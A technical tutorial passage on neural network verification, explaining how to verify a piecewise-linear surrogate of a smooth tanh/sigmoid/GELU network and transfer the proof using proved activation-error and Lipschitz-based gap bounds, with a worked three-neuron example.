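# Transferring proofs from a piecewise-linear surrogate to the smooth network in use

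## The claim to be transferred, and a case where it fails

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Verification tools can give exact answers for piecewise-linear networks, but many networks in use are smooth. For a smooth network, an engineer can build a piecewise-linear approximation, called the *surrogate*, verify it, and try to transfer the proof to the original. The proof carries over only if the engineer has a bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

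### Networks, activations and specifications

A feedforward network is a composition of layers. Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a vector x, computes Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to the result. In the networks considered here, the activation function acts on each entry of Ax + b separately, and each such entry is called a *preactivation*.

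Without activations, the whole network would be a single linear map. Some activations are *piecewise linear*, meaning that finitely many breakpoints divide the number line into intervals and the function is a straight line on each. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), for example, is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Hard tanh is a straight line between two limits and constant outside them. A network with only piecewise-linear activations is also piecewise linear, with regions of its input space in place of intervals.

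Other activations curve everywhere. The hyperbolic tangent tanh runs from −1 to 1 in an S shape, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) does the same from 0 to 1. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Throughout, f denotes the *smooth network*, taken as a function on real numbers. The surrogate g has the same weights as f but uses a piecewise-linear function in place of each smooth activation.

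A specification has two parts, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls them the precondition and the postcondition. In an example from the book about an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the precondition is that the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, while the network's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the network's score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. A *counterexample* is an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition.

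### Why complete verifiers need straight pieces

A *complete verifier*, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Three families of methods do this for piecewise-linear networks, and all of them rely on a ReLU having only two cases.

Mixed-integer programming optimises over linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The choice between a ReLU's two linear pieces becomes a variable a that is 0 or 1. For a ReLU with output y and preactivation z between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The constraints allow exactly the pairs (z, y) on the graph of ReLU, so any solution of the whole system is a real behaviour of the network.

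Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) uses this approach. A logical search picks a side, or phase, for each ReLU. Once it has picked them all, a linear program decides whether any input fits those phases and violates the specification. If a partial choice already makes the linear program infeasible, the solver records the conflicting phases and skips every combination that contains them.

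Branch-and-bound starts with a lower bound on the quantity of interest that takes little compute, and splits the problem wherever the bound is too weak. A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so after finitely many splits of ReLU input ranges at 0, the network is linear in each subproblem.

Deciding properties of this kind for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, note that the number of sets their exact analysis must track can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The number of cases is still finite, though. Tanh can't be divided into finitely many linear cases, because it is curved on every interval.

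Branch-and-bound tools can run directly on smooth networks. GenBaB, the method that Shi, Jin and colleagues present in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), encloses each curve between two straight lines and tightens the enclosure by splitting at well-chosen points. On one network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. Direct verification is therefore a viable alternative to using a surrogate, but it doesn't guarantee an answer, because the search may reach its time limit before it proves every subproblem.

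Constraint encodings lose completeness in a different way. Albarghouthi's encoding of the sigmoid allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73 for a preactivation between 0 and 1. The true sigmoid satisfies this looser constraint, so any proof that uses it also holds for the sigmoid. However, a reported counterexample may rely on an output that the sigmoid does not produce for the given preactivation.

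Nobody knows whether better engineering could close the gap completely. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if an algorithm exists for deciding every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the latter exists, and Bollig's 2026 notes still list the question as open. The equivalence does not cover GELU. According to *Verisig* (2018), reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true, and similar results hold for tanh. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites a result by Wurm that exact verification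 with arctan or ELU is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

However, Isac and colleagues point out that deciding whether an output can reach a threshold to within a small error ε is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise-linear activations, provided their slopes are bounded, as they are for tanh, sigmoid and GELU. Using a surrogate with a proved error bound is one way to introduce that tolerance.

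### The transfer argument

The *output gap* at an input is the difference between the outputs of f and g there. A *gap bound* δ is a proved upper limit on the size of this gap over the whole input region. If g meets the condition with slack δ throughout the region, then f also meets the condition there, because their outputs never differ by more than δ.

For a condition of the form "output ≥ c", the proof is one chain of inequalities, valid at every x in the region:

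f(x) ≥ g(x) − δ ≥ (c + δ) − δ = c.

The complete verifier proves the second inequality but not the first, because it does not analyze f. The first needs a separate proof over the same input region. Sampling cannot provide that proof, because the largest difference found on a set of test inputs may be smaller than the largest difference over the whole region. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh et al., 2026) follows this pattern. It replaces each activation with a piecewise-linear function plus a bounded error, then uses those errors to bound the worst-case difference between the two networks.

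It is tempting to skip the first inequality when the surrogate looks close. A network with three neurons shows what can go wrong.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The running example has one input x between −1 and 1 and one output:

y = 2·tanh(0.6·tanh(x) − 0.6·tanh(0.5x + 0.5)).

The network's first layer has two neurons, tanh(x) and tanh(0.5x + 0.5). Its second layer has one neuron, which takes as input 0.6 times their difference, and the output y is twice that neuron's value. The specification is y ≥ −0.85 for every x in [−1, 1]. A network this small does not need a surrogate, but readers can check the numbers with a calculator.

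The function T equals tanh at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the values are −0.7616, −0.4621, 0, 0.4621 and 0.7616, and is linear between neighbouring points. Replacing all three tanh functions with T gives g.

Verifying g completely takes a few lines. The first neuron changes piece at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The second receives 0.5x + 0.5, which runs from 0 to 1, so it changes piece only at x = 0. The third receives values between −0.457 and 0, all on a single piece of T. The surrogate is therefore a straight line on each of four intervals, and its values at their ends determine it:

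| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) | −0.8447 | −0.7688 | −0.5125 | −0.1661 | 0 |

The minimum of g is −0.8447, at x = −1. So g satisfies y ≥ −0.85 with slack 0.0053, and a complete verifier would correctly report a proof.

The claim is false for f. At x = −0.88, the two first-layer neurons output tanh(−0.88) = −0.7064 and tanh(0.06) = 0.0599. Multiplying their difference by 0.6 gives −0.4598, whose tanh is −0.4299. Doubling that gives about −0.860, which is the minimum of f to three decimals. The value of f stays below −0.85 from x = −1 to about x = −0.72, roughly 14% of the input interval.

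The straight lines cause this systematically. Tanh bends downward to the right of zero, so a line joining two of its points there runs below the curve; to the left of zero, the line runs above it. T is therefore never further from zero than tanh is. Near x = −0.88, the errors of all three neurons raise the output, by a total of 0.033, about six times the slack. At x = −1, where g has its minimum, the inputs to both first-layer neurons are at breakpoints, so these neurons contribute no error. The third neuron's error alone produces an output gap of about 0.011.

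Evaluating f at x = −1 would have exposed the problem here, since f(−1) is −0.8552. This check takes one run of the network, so it is worth making in any case. It does not replace a gap bound, because f can have its worst input elsewhere.

A finer surrogate looks like the natural repair. Halving the spacing of the points gives this:

| Spacing of points | Minimum of g | Is y ≥ −0.85 true of g? | Output gap at x = −0.88 |
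|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8447 | yes, slack 0.0053 | 0.0334 |
| 0.25 | −0.8494 | yes, slack 0.0006 | 0.0124 |
| 0.125 | −0.8572 | no | 0.0028 |

At spacing 0.25, the gap between the surrogate and f at x = −0.88 shrinks by a factor of almost three, but the false property still passes. At 0.125, the property correctly fails. The verifier's output at 0.25 gives no reason to refine again, because the pass looks the same as one for a property that f really has. The finest surrogate in the table can fail in the same way at a slightly lower threshold, since y ≥ −0.858 is true of it and false of f. A closer surrogate narrows the range of thresholds at which a false property can pass, but only a gap bound shows where that range ends.

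A gap bound would have correctly blocked the transfer. Any valid δ for the surrogate with spacing 0.5 must be at least 0.033, because the outputs differ by that much at x = −0.88. The verifier would then have had to prove g(x) ≥ −0.817 or a stricter bound, which g violates at x = −1.

### The work in order

The *deployed function* is the function that the inference code computes. It may differ from f because the code may look up tanh in a table, replace GELU with a polynomial, or work in integers, and floating-point code rounds at almost every step. A proof that f has a property on the real numbers therefore does not by itself prove that the deployed function has it.

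1. Name the deployed function: which code, which number format, which version of each activation.
2. Build g. This requires, for every activation, an interval that contains all the preactivations it can receive over the input region.
3. Bound the error of each activation, meaning the largest difference between the smooth function and its replacement on that interval.
4. Carry those errors through the later layers to a gap bound δ.
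5. Tighten the specification by δ and give it to a complete verifier together with g. For a lower limit c, the verifier must prove g(x) ≥ c + δ.
6. Account for the difference between f and the deployed function, with a further bound that also comes out of the slack.

The alternative is to deploy g, so that the verified network is the one in use. There is then no gap between f and g to account for, and steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. The arithmetic of step 6 still applies, and g may not perform the task as well as f did.

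## Building the surrogate and bounding the error of each activation

The size of each activation error e depends on the inputs that the neuron can receive, so building g starts with their range.

### Preactivation ranges for both networks

A neuron's *preactivation range* is the interval of inputs it can receive, and it must hold for both f and g. The two networks have the same first-layer preactivations because they apply the same weights to the same input. In the running example, the first-layer neurons have the ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 1].

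After the first replaced layer, the same neuron can receive different inputs in f and g. The third neuron receives values between −0.4598 and 0 in f, but between −0.4570 and 0 in g. A range computed on g alone would miss values the neuron receives in f near x = −0.88, which is where f violates the specification.

A range computed on f alone can also be too narrow. If the engineer moves the breakpoints of T slightly off the curve to reduce its error, as described below, the third neuron of g receives values as low as −0.4639, which never occur in f. An error bound proved on f's range doesn't cover them. The limits l and u in the verifier's ReLU constraints also come from such ranges. If a limit is too tight, it removes real behaviours of g from the search, and the verifier can report a proof of a false statement.

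Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, solve this problem for encrypted inference, where polynomials replace the activations. Working layer by layer, they use an ordinary verifier to bound the preactivations of f after adding an extra term to every earlier activation's output. Each term may take any value within the proved error bound of that activation's replacement. They then fit the new replacement to the resulting range and bound its error. The range holds for both networks, since setting every extra term to zero gives f and setting each to the replacement's actual error gives g. Ranges estimated from sample inputs, a common shortcut, lack this guarantee.

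In the running example, each first-layer error is at most 0.0241 and is multiplied by 0.6 on its way to the third neuron. Widening f's range by 0.6 × 2 × 0.0241 on each side gives [−0.489, 0.029], which is valid for both networks.

Interval arithmetic, which Schwartz and colleagues use to set their ranges, takes less computation. It carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. For the third neuron it gives the wider range [−0.914, 0.457], because it treats the two first-layer outputs as if they could vary independently. This range needs no extra terms as long as every linear piece joins two points on the curve within the range, because such a piece only takes values between the curve's values at its ends. However, widening the range from [−0.489, 0.029] to [−0.914, 0.457] raises the largest error of T from 0.0141 to 0.0233.

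### The error of a chord

The simplest replacement joins points on the curve with straight lines, or *chords*. Suppose a chord p meets a smooth activation σ at a and b, a distance h apart. For a given z between them, choose the constant K that makes

σ(t) − p(t) − K(t − a)(t − b)

equal to zero at t = z. The expression is also zero at a and b. A smooth function with three zeros has a second derivative that vanishes somewhere between the outer two, and here that means K = σ″(ξ)/2 for some ξ between a and b. So

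σ(z) − p(z) = ½·σ″(ξ)·(z − a)(z − b).

Between a and b, the product (z − a)(z − b) is largest in absolute value at the midpoint, where it equals −h²/4. The error of the chord is therefore at most (h²/8)·M, where M is the maximum of |σ″| on that interval.

For tanh, the second derivative is −2t(1 − t²) with t = tanh(z). Its maximum absolute value is M = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, reached at t = ±1/√3. At spacing 0.5, the formula gives an error of at most 0.0241, close to the true maximum of 0.0233. At spacing 0.25, it gives at most 0.0060. M is about 0.096 for the sigmoid and 0.798 for GELU.

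### Choosing breakpoints

With N equal pieces on a range of width w, the spacing is w/N, so the formula guarantees an error of at most e once

N ≥ w·√(M/(8e)).

The number of pieces grows as 1/√e, so making the error e a hundred times smaller takes ten times as many pieces. Designers of arithmetic circuits face the same trade-off. Sasao, Frenzen and Butler (2010), in *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, study how the number of pieces depends on the interval and the error.

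Equal spacing wastes pieces where the curve is nearly straight. An engineer can instead let the spacing follow the curvature, using h = √(8e/|σ″(z)|) near each point z. The number of pieces is then roughly the integral of √(|σ″(z)|/(8e)) over the range. For tanh, the two rules compare as follows:

| Range | Error e | Equal pieces | Curvature-based pieces (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.001 | 20 | 17 |
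| [−1, 1] | 0.0001 | 63 | 53 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.001 | 79 | 37 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.0001 | 249 | 117 |

Curvature-based spacing needs less than half as many pieces as equal spacing on a long range, but the difference is small on a short range, where equal spacing is easier to check. For tanh, the integral that gives the curvature-based count is finite over the whole number line, at about 1.2/√e pieces for a maximum error of e, so widening an already wide range adds almost no pieces.

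Both rules need the second derivative. Schwartz and colleagues adapt a 1960s method by Richard Bellman that needs only the function's values on a fine grid. It is a dynamic program, which solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. When a piece starts at a given grid point and q pieces are left to use, the program computes two errors for each possible end point: the chord's largest error on the grid, and the smallest achievable error on the rest of the range with q − 1 pieces. The larger of the two is the error for that end point, and the program chooses the end point that minimizes it.

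The running time grows as the number of pieces times the cube of the number of grid points. One run finds the lowest error for every number of pieces up to the chosen limit. The resulting table is useful later for dividing a limited total number of pieces among neurons. The method suits learned activations, which have no standard shape, but for tanh a rule based on curvature gets most of the benefit with far less computation.

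Even without a program, balancing the errors helps. The largest error is 0.0233 on the outer chords of T, which cover inputs between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value, and 0.0141 on the inner chords. Moving the breakpoints from ±0.5 to ±0.5525 brings both errors to 0.0186 without adding pieces.

### Tails

One constant piece is enough where tanh is almost flat, however far the range extends. If the replacement stays at tanh(L) for all z > L, its error there is below 1 − tanh(L) = 2/(exp(2L) + 1). Choosing L ≈ 3.80 gives a bound of 0.001.

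GELU approaches zero on the left and the line y = z on the right, so a flat right tail would be wrong. Kern and colleagues cover all functions that approach a straight line in each direction, provided that the difference between the function and the line shrinks steadily beyond some point. A check at a single cut-off point then covers the whole tail, and a binary search finds a cut-off that meets the tolerance. For GELU, the difference from y = z is about 0.004 at z = 3 and decreases from there.

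### Shifting the chords

Where a curve bends downward, a chord lies below it by an error between 0 and some maximum E. Raising the chord by E/2 makes the error run from −E/2 to E/2, which halves its largest size. This reduces the number of pieces needed for a fixed tolerance by a factor of about √2.

If each chord moves separately, neighbouring pieces may no longer meet. Rebennack and Kallrath (2014), in *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions*, avoid this by shifting the values at the breakpoints, which neighbouring pieces share. Their optimisation models choose the breakpoints and shifts together and can find the smallest number of breakpoints for a given tolerance. On ten test functions, their approximations needed up to ten times fewer breakpoints than equal spacing. They warn that the full models are hard to solve except for modest numbers of breakpoints,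 and also give heuristics that place the breakpoints one after another.

Moving T's values at ±0.5 and ±1 away from zero by 0.0117 is enough to reduce its largest error on [−1, 1] from 0.0233 to 0.0117. The new function is still continuous and passes through the origin.

After the shift, the surrogate is no longer exact at the breakpoints, which is why the third neuron's preactivation at x = −1 changes from −0.4570 to −0.4639. A shifted sigmoid can also produce values slightly below 0 or above 1, which may matter if a later step uses them as probabilities.

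It also gives up one-sided errors, which can be more useful than smaller ones. Suppose a neuron's replacement never exceeds the true activation, and raising that neuron's output never lowers the network's output. Its error can then only lower g, so a lower limit proved for g needs no margin for this neuron. In the running example, the errors near x = −0.88 all raise g, which would be harmless if the specification were an upper limit on y, but it is a lower limit.

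Rebennack and Kallrath prove that lowering a two-sided approximation by its tolerance δ gives a one-sided approximation with tolerance 2δ, and that no one-sided approximation with tolerance 2δ has fewer breakpoints than the best two-sided one with tolerance δ. An engineer should keep the chords on one side of the function if error in that direction is known to be harmless, and shift them otherwise.

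### Proving the error

The largest error on a grid can be smaller than the true maximum, so it is not an upper bound. The same is true of the largest output gap on a set of test inputs. For T on [−1, 1], checking every multiple of 0.1 finds a largest error of 0.0225, at z = ±0.7, but the true maximum is 0.0233, near z = ±0.747. Rebennack and Kallrath point out that finding the largest deviation for an arbitrary continuous function is NP-hard. Extra information about slopes or curvature makes the problem tractable.

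For unshifted chords on tanh, the chord formula gives a proven bound on the error. Other methods are useful when the engineer wants a tighter bound, has shifted the chords, or cannot easily bound the second derivative.

One method samples the error and adds a term based on a *Lipschitz* constant L, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a tool for verifying systems with neural-network controllers, replaces activations with polynomials and divides the input range into equal cells. It takes the largest error at the cells' midpoints and adds L times the cell width. The same term works for chords, because a chord's slope is an average slope of the curve and so can't exceed L. Every point is within half a cell of a midpoint, and over that distance the curve and the chord can each change by at most L times half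 the cell width, so the error can grow by at most L times the cell width.

Schwartz and colleagues derive a similar correction for their grid. They assume a procedure that takes an interval and returns limits on the activation's slope there. Their error bound is the largest error at any grid point plus the grid spacing multiplied by the sum of the activation's steepest slope and the replacement's steepest slope.

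Adding the largest slopes of tanh and the chord overstates how fast the error between them can change, because both rise together. On the chord of T from 0.5 to 1, the slope of tanh lies between 0.420 and 0.786 and the chord's slope is 0.599, so the sum is 1.385. Subtracting the chord's slope from both limits on the slope of tanh shows that the error changes at a rate of at most 0.188. This bound is more than seven times tighter and needs no extra assumptions.

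A bound M on the second derivative gives an even tighter error bound. Where the error peaks inside a piece, the slope of the error is zero. If the breakpoints are grid points, a grid point of the same piece lies within Δ/2 of the peak, where Δ is the grid spacing, and the error there is lower by at most M·Δ²/8. Adding M·Δ²/8 to the largest error on the grid therefore gives a proved bound.

Interval arithmetic can also bound the error directly, by enclosing σ − p on each cell and rounding outward. The bound can be loose because the method encloses σ and p separately and then subtracts. On the cell from 0.7 to 0.8, tanh lies in [0.604, 0.664] and the chord in [0.582, 0.642], so the computed bound is 0.082, although the true error never exceeds 0.0233.

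The following bounds all concern the same chord, from 0.5 to 1, whose true largest error is 0.0233:

| Method | 5 cells | 500 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Chord formula (needs no cells) | 0.0241 | 0.0241 |
| Grid error plus sum of steepest slopes | 0.161 | 0.0247 |
| Midpoint error plus Lipschitz term | 0.102 | 0.0241 |
| Interval arithmetic on each cell | 0.082 | 0.0239 |
| Grid error plus slope of the difference | 0.0318 | 0.0234 |
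| Grid error plus second-derivative term | 0.0234 | 0.0233 |

With a few hundred cells, every method gives a usable bound for this chord. The calculation is short, and if many neurons share an activation, one table of errors is enough for all of them. Kern and colleagues check the pieces of their reference approximation with interval arithmetic and add subintervals where the check fails. They describe this step as computationally demanding, but run it only once for each type of activation.

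At much smaller errors, interval arithmetic breaks down. Chevillard, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient and accurate computation of upper bounds of approximation errors*, explain that the cells have to be about as narrow as the error itself. Authors of mathematical function libraries may need errors near 2⁻¹²⁰, which would mean an impossible number of cells. The method that Chevillard and colleagues built into Sollya, a software tool for such work, proceeds differently:

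1. Search numerically for the point with the largest error. The error there, computed with interval arithmetic, is a proved lower bound ℓ on the maximum.
2. Propose an upper bound u slightly above ℓ, within a relative tolerance that the user chooses.
3. Find a polynomial q that follows σ very closely, with a proved bound on the difference.
4. Prove that p and q differ by less than u minus that bound, by showing that two polynomials stay positive on the interval.

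The triangle inequality then proves that p and σ differ by at most u. The last step works because p and q are both polynomials, and polynomials have exact positivity tests. If the numerical search misses the true peak, the positivity test fails and the program returns no bound. Here p is a straight line, so an engineer can run the method once per piece. The method is more than a surrogate with an error of 0.01 needs, but it gives a tight certified bound with little manual work.

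Schwartz and colleagues prove the grid correction but leave it out of their implementation because they found it negligible in the cases they checked by hand. Their grids have 1,000 points. On a range like [−1, 1], the correction for tanh would be about 0.004, which is small next to the 0.0233 error of T but four times the error of a surrogate with 20 equal pieces. The true discrepancy is probably far smaller, since the second-derivative term for the same grid is about 0.0000004, so their judgement may well be right. However, their theorem covers only the corrected error. The program uses the uncorrected error, which is never too large but can be too small, so the output ranges it reports are not proved. Adding the second-derivative term would fix this with almost no extra computation wherever a bound on the curvature is available.

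### Rewriting the surrogate with ReLUs

Many complete verifiers accept only ReLU networks. Schwartz and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs, so converting the surrogate to that form adds no error.

To construct the sum, start at the left end z₀ of the range, where the replacement has the value y₀ and the slope m₀. At each breakpoint zⱼ, the slope changes from mⱼ₋₁ to mⱼ. Then, for every z in the range,

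y₀ + m₀·(z − z₀) + Σⱼ (mⱼ − mⱼ₋₁)·ReLU(z − zⱼ)

equals the replacement. Each ReLU is zero to the left of its breakpoint, and to the right it adds exactly the change in slope.

T has slope 0.5990 on its outer pieces and 0.9242 on both inner ones. Because the slope doesn't change at 0, that breakpoint drops out, and on [−1, 1]

T(z) = −0.7616 + 0.5990·(z + 1) + 0.3253·ReLU(z + 0.5) − 0.3253·ReLU(z − 0.5).

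Tight ranges make the sum shorter. The second neuron's range is [0, 1], which contains only the breakpoint at 0.5, so this neuron needs one ReLU. The third neuron's range, [−0.489, 0.029], contains no change of slope at all, and T is just 0.9242·z there. The whole surrogate then has three ReLUs:

g(x) = 1.1091·[−0.7616 + 0.5990·(x + 1) + 0.3253·ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.3253·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.9242·(0.5x + 0.5) + 0.3253·ReLU(0.5x)].

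In a larger network, each smooth neuron becomes a group of ReLU neurons with the same incoming weights but different biases, one for each breakpoint. The slope changes become part of the next layer's weights. A ReLU neuron can also represent the linear term, since z − z₀ equals ReLU(z − z₀) throughout the range.

The rewriting can make the verifier's search harder. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but only three can occur for the two in T, because z can't be above 0.5 and below −0.5 at once. With k breakpoints there are 2^k combinations, of which only k + 1 can occur, one for each piece. A verifier can rule out the impossible ones but may spend time doing so. Antal and colleagues avoid the problem for hard tanh and hard sigmoid by handling these functions directly and splitting the set of possible values once for each piece. A surrogate with many pieces would need an extension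 of their method.

Rounding the coefficients can also change the function slightly. With the four-decimal coefficients above, the formula for T gives 0.7617 at z = 1, while the original definition gives 0.7616. The safest order is to write the coefficients to the verifier's input file first, then bound the activation error of the function in that file.

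## Carrying activation errors to the output with Lipschitz constants

An activation error e applies to a single neuron. To get a gap bound δ for the whole network, an engineer has to track every error through the later layers, which can enlarge or shrink it.

### From one neuron to the output

In f, a neuron receives some input z and outputs σ(z). The same neuron in g receives a slightly different input ẑ, because the earlier layers already differ, and applies the replacement σ̂. Inserting σ(ẑ) between the two outputs separates these two causes:

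|σ(z) − σ̂(ẑ)| ≤ |σ(z) − σ(ẑ)| + |σ(ẑ) − σ̂(ẑ)| ≤ Λ|z − ẑ| + e.

Here Λ is a Lipschitz constant of σ, its largest absolute slope on an interval that contains both z and ẑ. It is at most 1 for tanh, 0.25 for the sigmoid and about 1.129 for GELU. The inequality uses the activation error only at ẑ, so e has to hold only on the range of g, while Λ has to hold on the ranges of both networks.

Inserting σ̂(z) instead gives a second bound:

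|σ(z) − σ̂(ẑ)| ≤ |σ(z) − σ̂(z)| + |σ̂(z) − σ̂(ẑ)| ≤ e + Λ̂|z − ẑ|,

where Λ̂ is the steepest slope of the replacement. Now e has to hold on the range of f. An engineer can read Λ̂ off the list of pieces. For unshifted chords with both ends inside the range, Λ̂ never exceeds Λ. If e holds on both ranges, the engineer can use whichever slope is smaller, neuron by neuron.

To extend this to a layer, let dᵢ be the vector of differences between f and g after the activations of layer i, in absolute value. Both networks receive the same input, so d₀ = 0. The biases cancel, and the weights Wᵢ turn earlier differences into preactivation differences of at most |Wᵢ|dᵢ₋₁, where |Wᵢ| contains the absolute values of the weights. Therefore

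dᵢ ≤ Λᵢ ⊙ (|Wᵢ|dᵢ₋₁) + eᵢ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. After K hidden layers, the output gap is at most |W_{K+1}|d_K.

Schwartz and colleagues use the version with the smooth activation's slopes, and prove that the result is a weighted sum of the activation errors:

δ = Σⱼ Sⱼeⱼ.

The factor Sⱼ is the *sensitivity weight* of neuron j. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, it is the absolute value of the weight that connects the neuron to the output. For an earlier neuron, it is

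Sⱼ = Σₖ |wₖⱼ|·Λₖ·Sₖ,

where k runs over the neurons of the next layer and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. The calculation resembles the one for a gradient, with absolute weights and worst-case slopes in place of the actual ones. A network with several outputs has one set of sensitivity weights for each.

### The gap bound for the running example

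The third neuron of the running example has an outgoing weight of 2, so its sensitivity weight is 2. Each first-layer neuron reaches it through a weight of size 0.6, and the steepest slope of tanh is 1, which gives 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 1.2. Hence

δ = 1.2e₁ + 1.2e₂ + 2e₃,

or 4.4e if all three neurons have the same error bound e.

| Spacing of points | Activation error e | Gap bound 4.4e | Gap at x = −0.88 | Largest gap on [−1, 1] |
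|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0233 | 0.103 | 0.033 | about 0.0535 |
| 0.25 | 0.0060 | 0.0265 | 0.012 | about 0.0185 |

At spacing 0.5, the two networks differ most near x = −0.28, not at x = −0.88, where f has its minimum. The proved bound of 0.103 is almost twice the largest gap.

Part of the excess comes from using the same e for all three neurons. The third neuron of g only receives values in [−0.457, 0], where the error of T is at most 0.0141. Using this figure for e₃ gives

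δ = 2.4 × 0.0233 + 2 × 0.0141 ≈ 0.084.

Using the surrogate's slopes lowers δ slightly, to 0.080, because T is nowhere steeper than 0.9242 and the first two sensitivity weights therefore fall from 1.2 to 1.109. The improvement shrinks as T gets more pieces, because the chords near zero become almost as steep as tanh.

### Growth with depth

A simpler calculation reduces each layer to one number, its norm, which limits how much the layer can enlarge a vector. The bound on a layer's error is multiplied by the norms of all later layers and the steepest slopes of their activations. The spectral norm measures vectors by Euclidean length. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the product of spectral norms as easy to compute but typically a loose bound. Another common norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, which measures vectors by their largest absolute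 entry.

Two made-up networks show how these bounds grow. In each network, every layer has two neurons and the same weight matrix, and every activation has slope at most 1 and error e. The rows of the matrix are (0.9, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.4) in network A, and (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) in network B. The entries below are bounds on the difference at any neuron in the last layer, in multiples of e.

| Layers | A: recursion | A: row sums | A: spectral norms | B: recursion | B: row sums | B: spectral norms |
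|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 113 | 25.6 | 10 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 6,650 | 110 | 20 | 20 | 4.8 |

In network A, the row sums are 1.5 and 0.5. The norm applies the larger sum to both neurons, so the bound grows like 1.5 to the power of the depth. The entrywise recursion bounds each neuron separately, and its bound grows only linearly with depth.

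In network B, the spectral norm gives the smaller bound. The matrix shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length, and no input makes both 0.5a + 0.5b and 0.5a − 0.5b as large as the absolute weights allow. The recursion doesn't account for this because it discards the minus sign. The product of row-sum norms never gives a smaller bound than the recursion, but the product of spectral norms can. The spectral and recursive bounds both take little compute, so an engineer can calculate both and keep the smaller one.

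The activation function also affects the error bound. Twelve GELU layers can contribute a factor of 1.129¹² ≈ 4.3 even if the weights don't amplify errors, whereas each sigmoid layer divides earlier errors by at least four before the next weights apply.

### Where the slack enters

Schwartz and colleagues attribute most of the slack in their bound to using the steepest slope over a neuron's entire range, when the inputs that occur may lie where the curve is flatter. Taking the absolute values of the weights adds more slack, because errors of opposite sign can no longer cancel.

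Both effects appear in the running example at spacing 0.5 when the inputs are restricted to the interval from −1 to −0.5. The third neuron then receives values between −0.460 and −0.415 in both networks, and tanh has slope at most 0.846 on that range. The ranges of the second and third neurons also shrink, which lowers their errors to 0.0139 and 0.0091. The recursion gives a bound of 0.056, and the largest gap on this part of the region is about 0.048.

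Splitting the region doesn't help as much for x between 0 and 1, where the bound stays at 0.084. The bound is loose here because it ignores the signs of the errors. T lies below tanh at both first-layer neurons, and the network subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, so the two errors partly cancel. Their combined effect on the third neuron is at most 0.6 × 0.0233, half of what the recursion allows. Using this smaller value lowers the bound to 0.056.

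For the remaining inputs, from −0.5 to 0, narrower ranges give a bound of 0.060. This is the largest of the three bounds, so δ = 0.060 is a valid gap bound for the whole region, down from 0.103 for the same surrogate. Differential verification, which tracks both networks layer by layer, automates this kind of calculation.

Loose bounds are also a problem for other ways of simplifying networks. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, shrink a network by replacing neurons with linear combinations of others in the same layer. They prove a bound on the resulting error but call it "still not very practical". In their experiments, the error on unseen data did not exceed the error on the data used to build the smaller network, but this does not prove a bound.

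### Tighter Lipschitz estimates

A more flexible derivation allows better Lipschitz estimates into the bound. Convert f into g one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each conversion changes the outputs of one layer by at most that layer's activation errors, and the later layers, which are still smooth, carry the change to the output. If Lᵢ is a Lipschitz constant for all the layers after layer i taken together, then

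δ ≤ Σᵢ Lᵢ‖eᵢ‖,

where ‖eᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of errors. Any method that bounds several layers jointly can supply Lᵢ.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a standard method of this kind. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets out its starting point: between any two inputs, the average slope of an activation lies between known limits α and β. If the two inputs differ by Δz and the outputs by Δσ, then

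(Δσ − αΔz)(Δσ − βΔz) ≤ 0.

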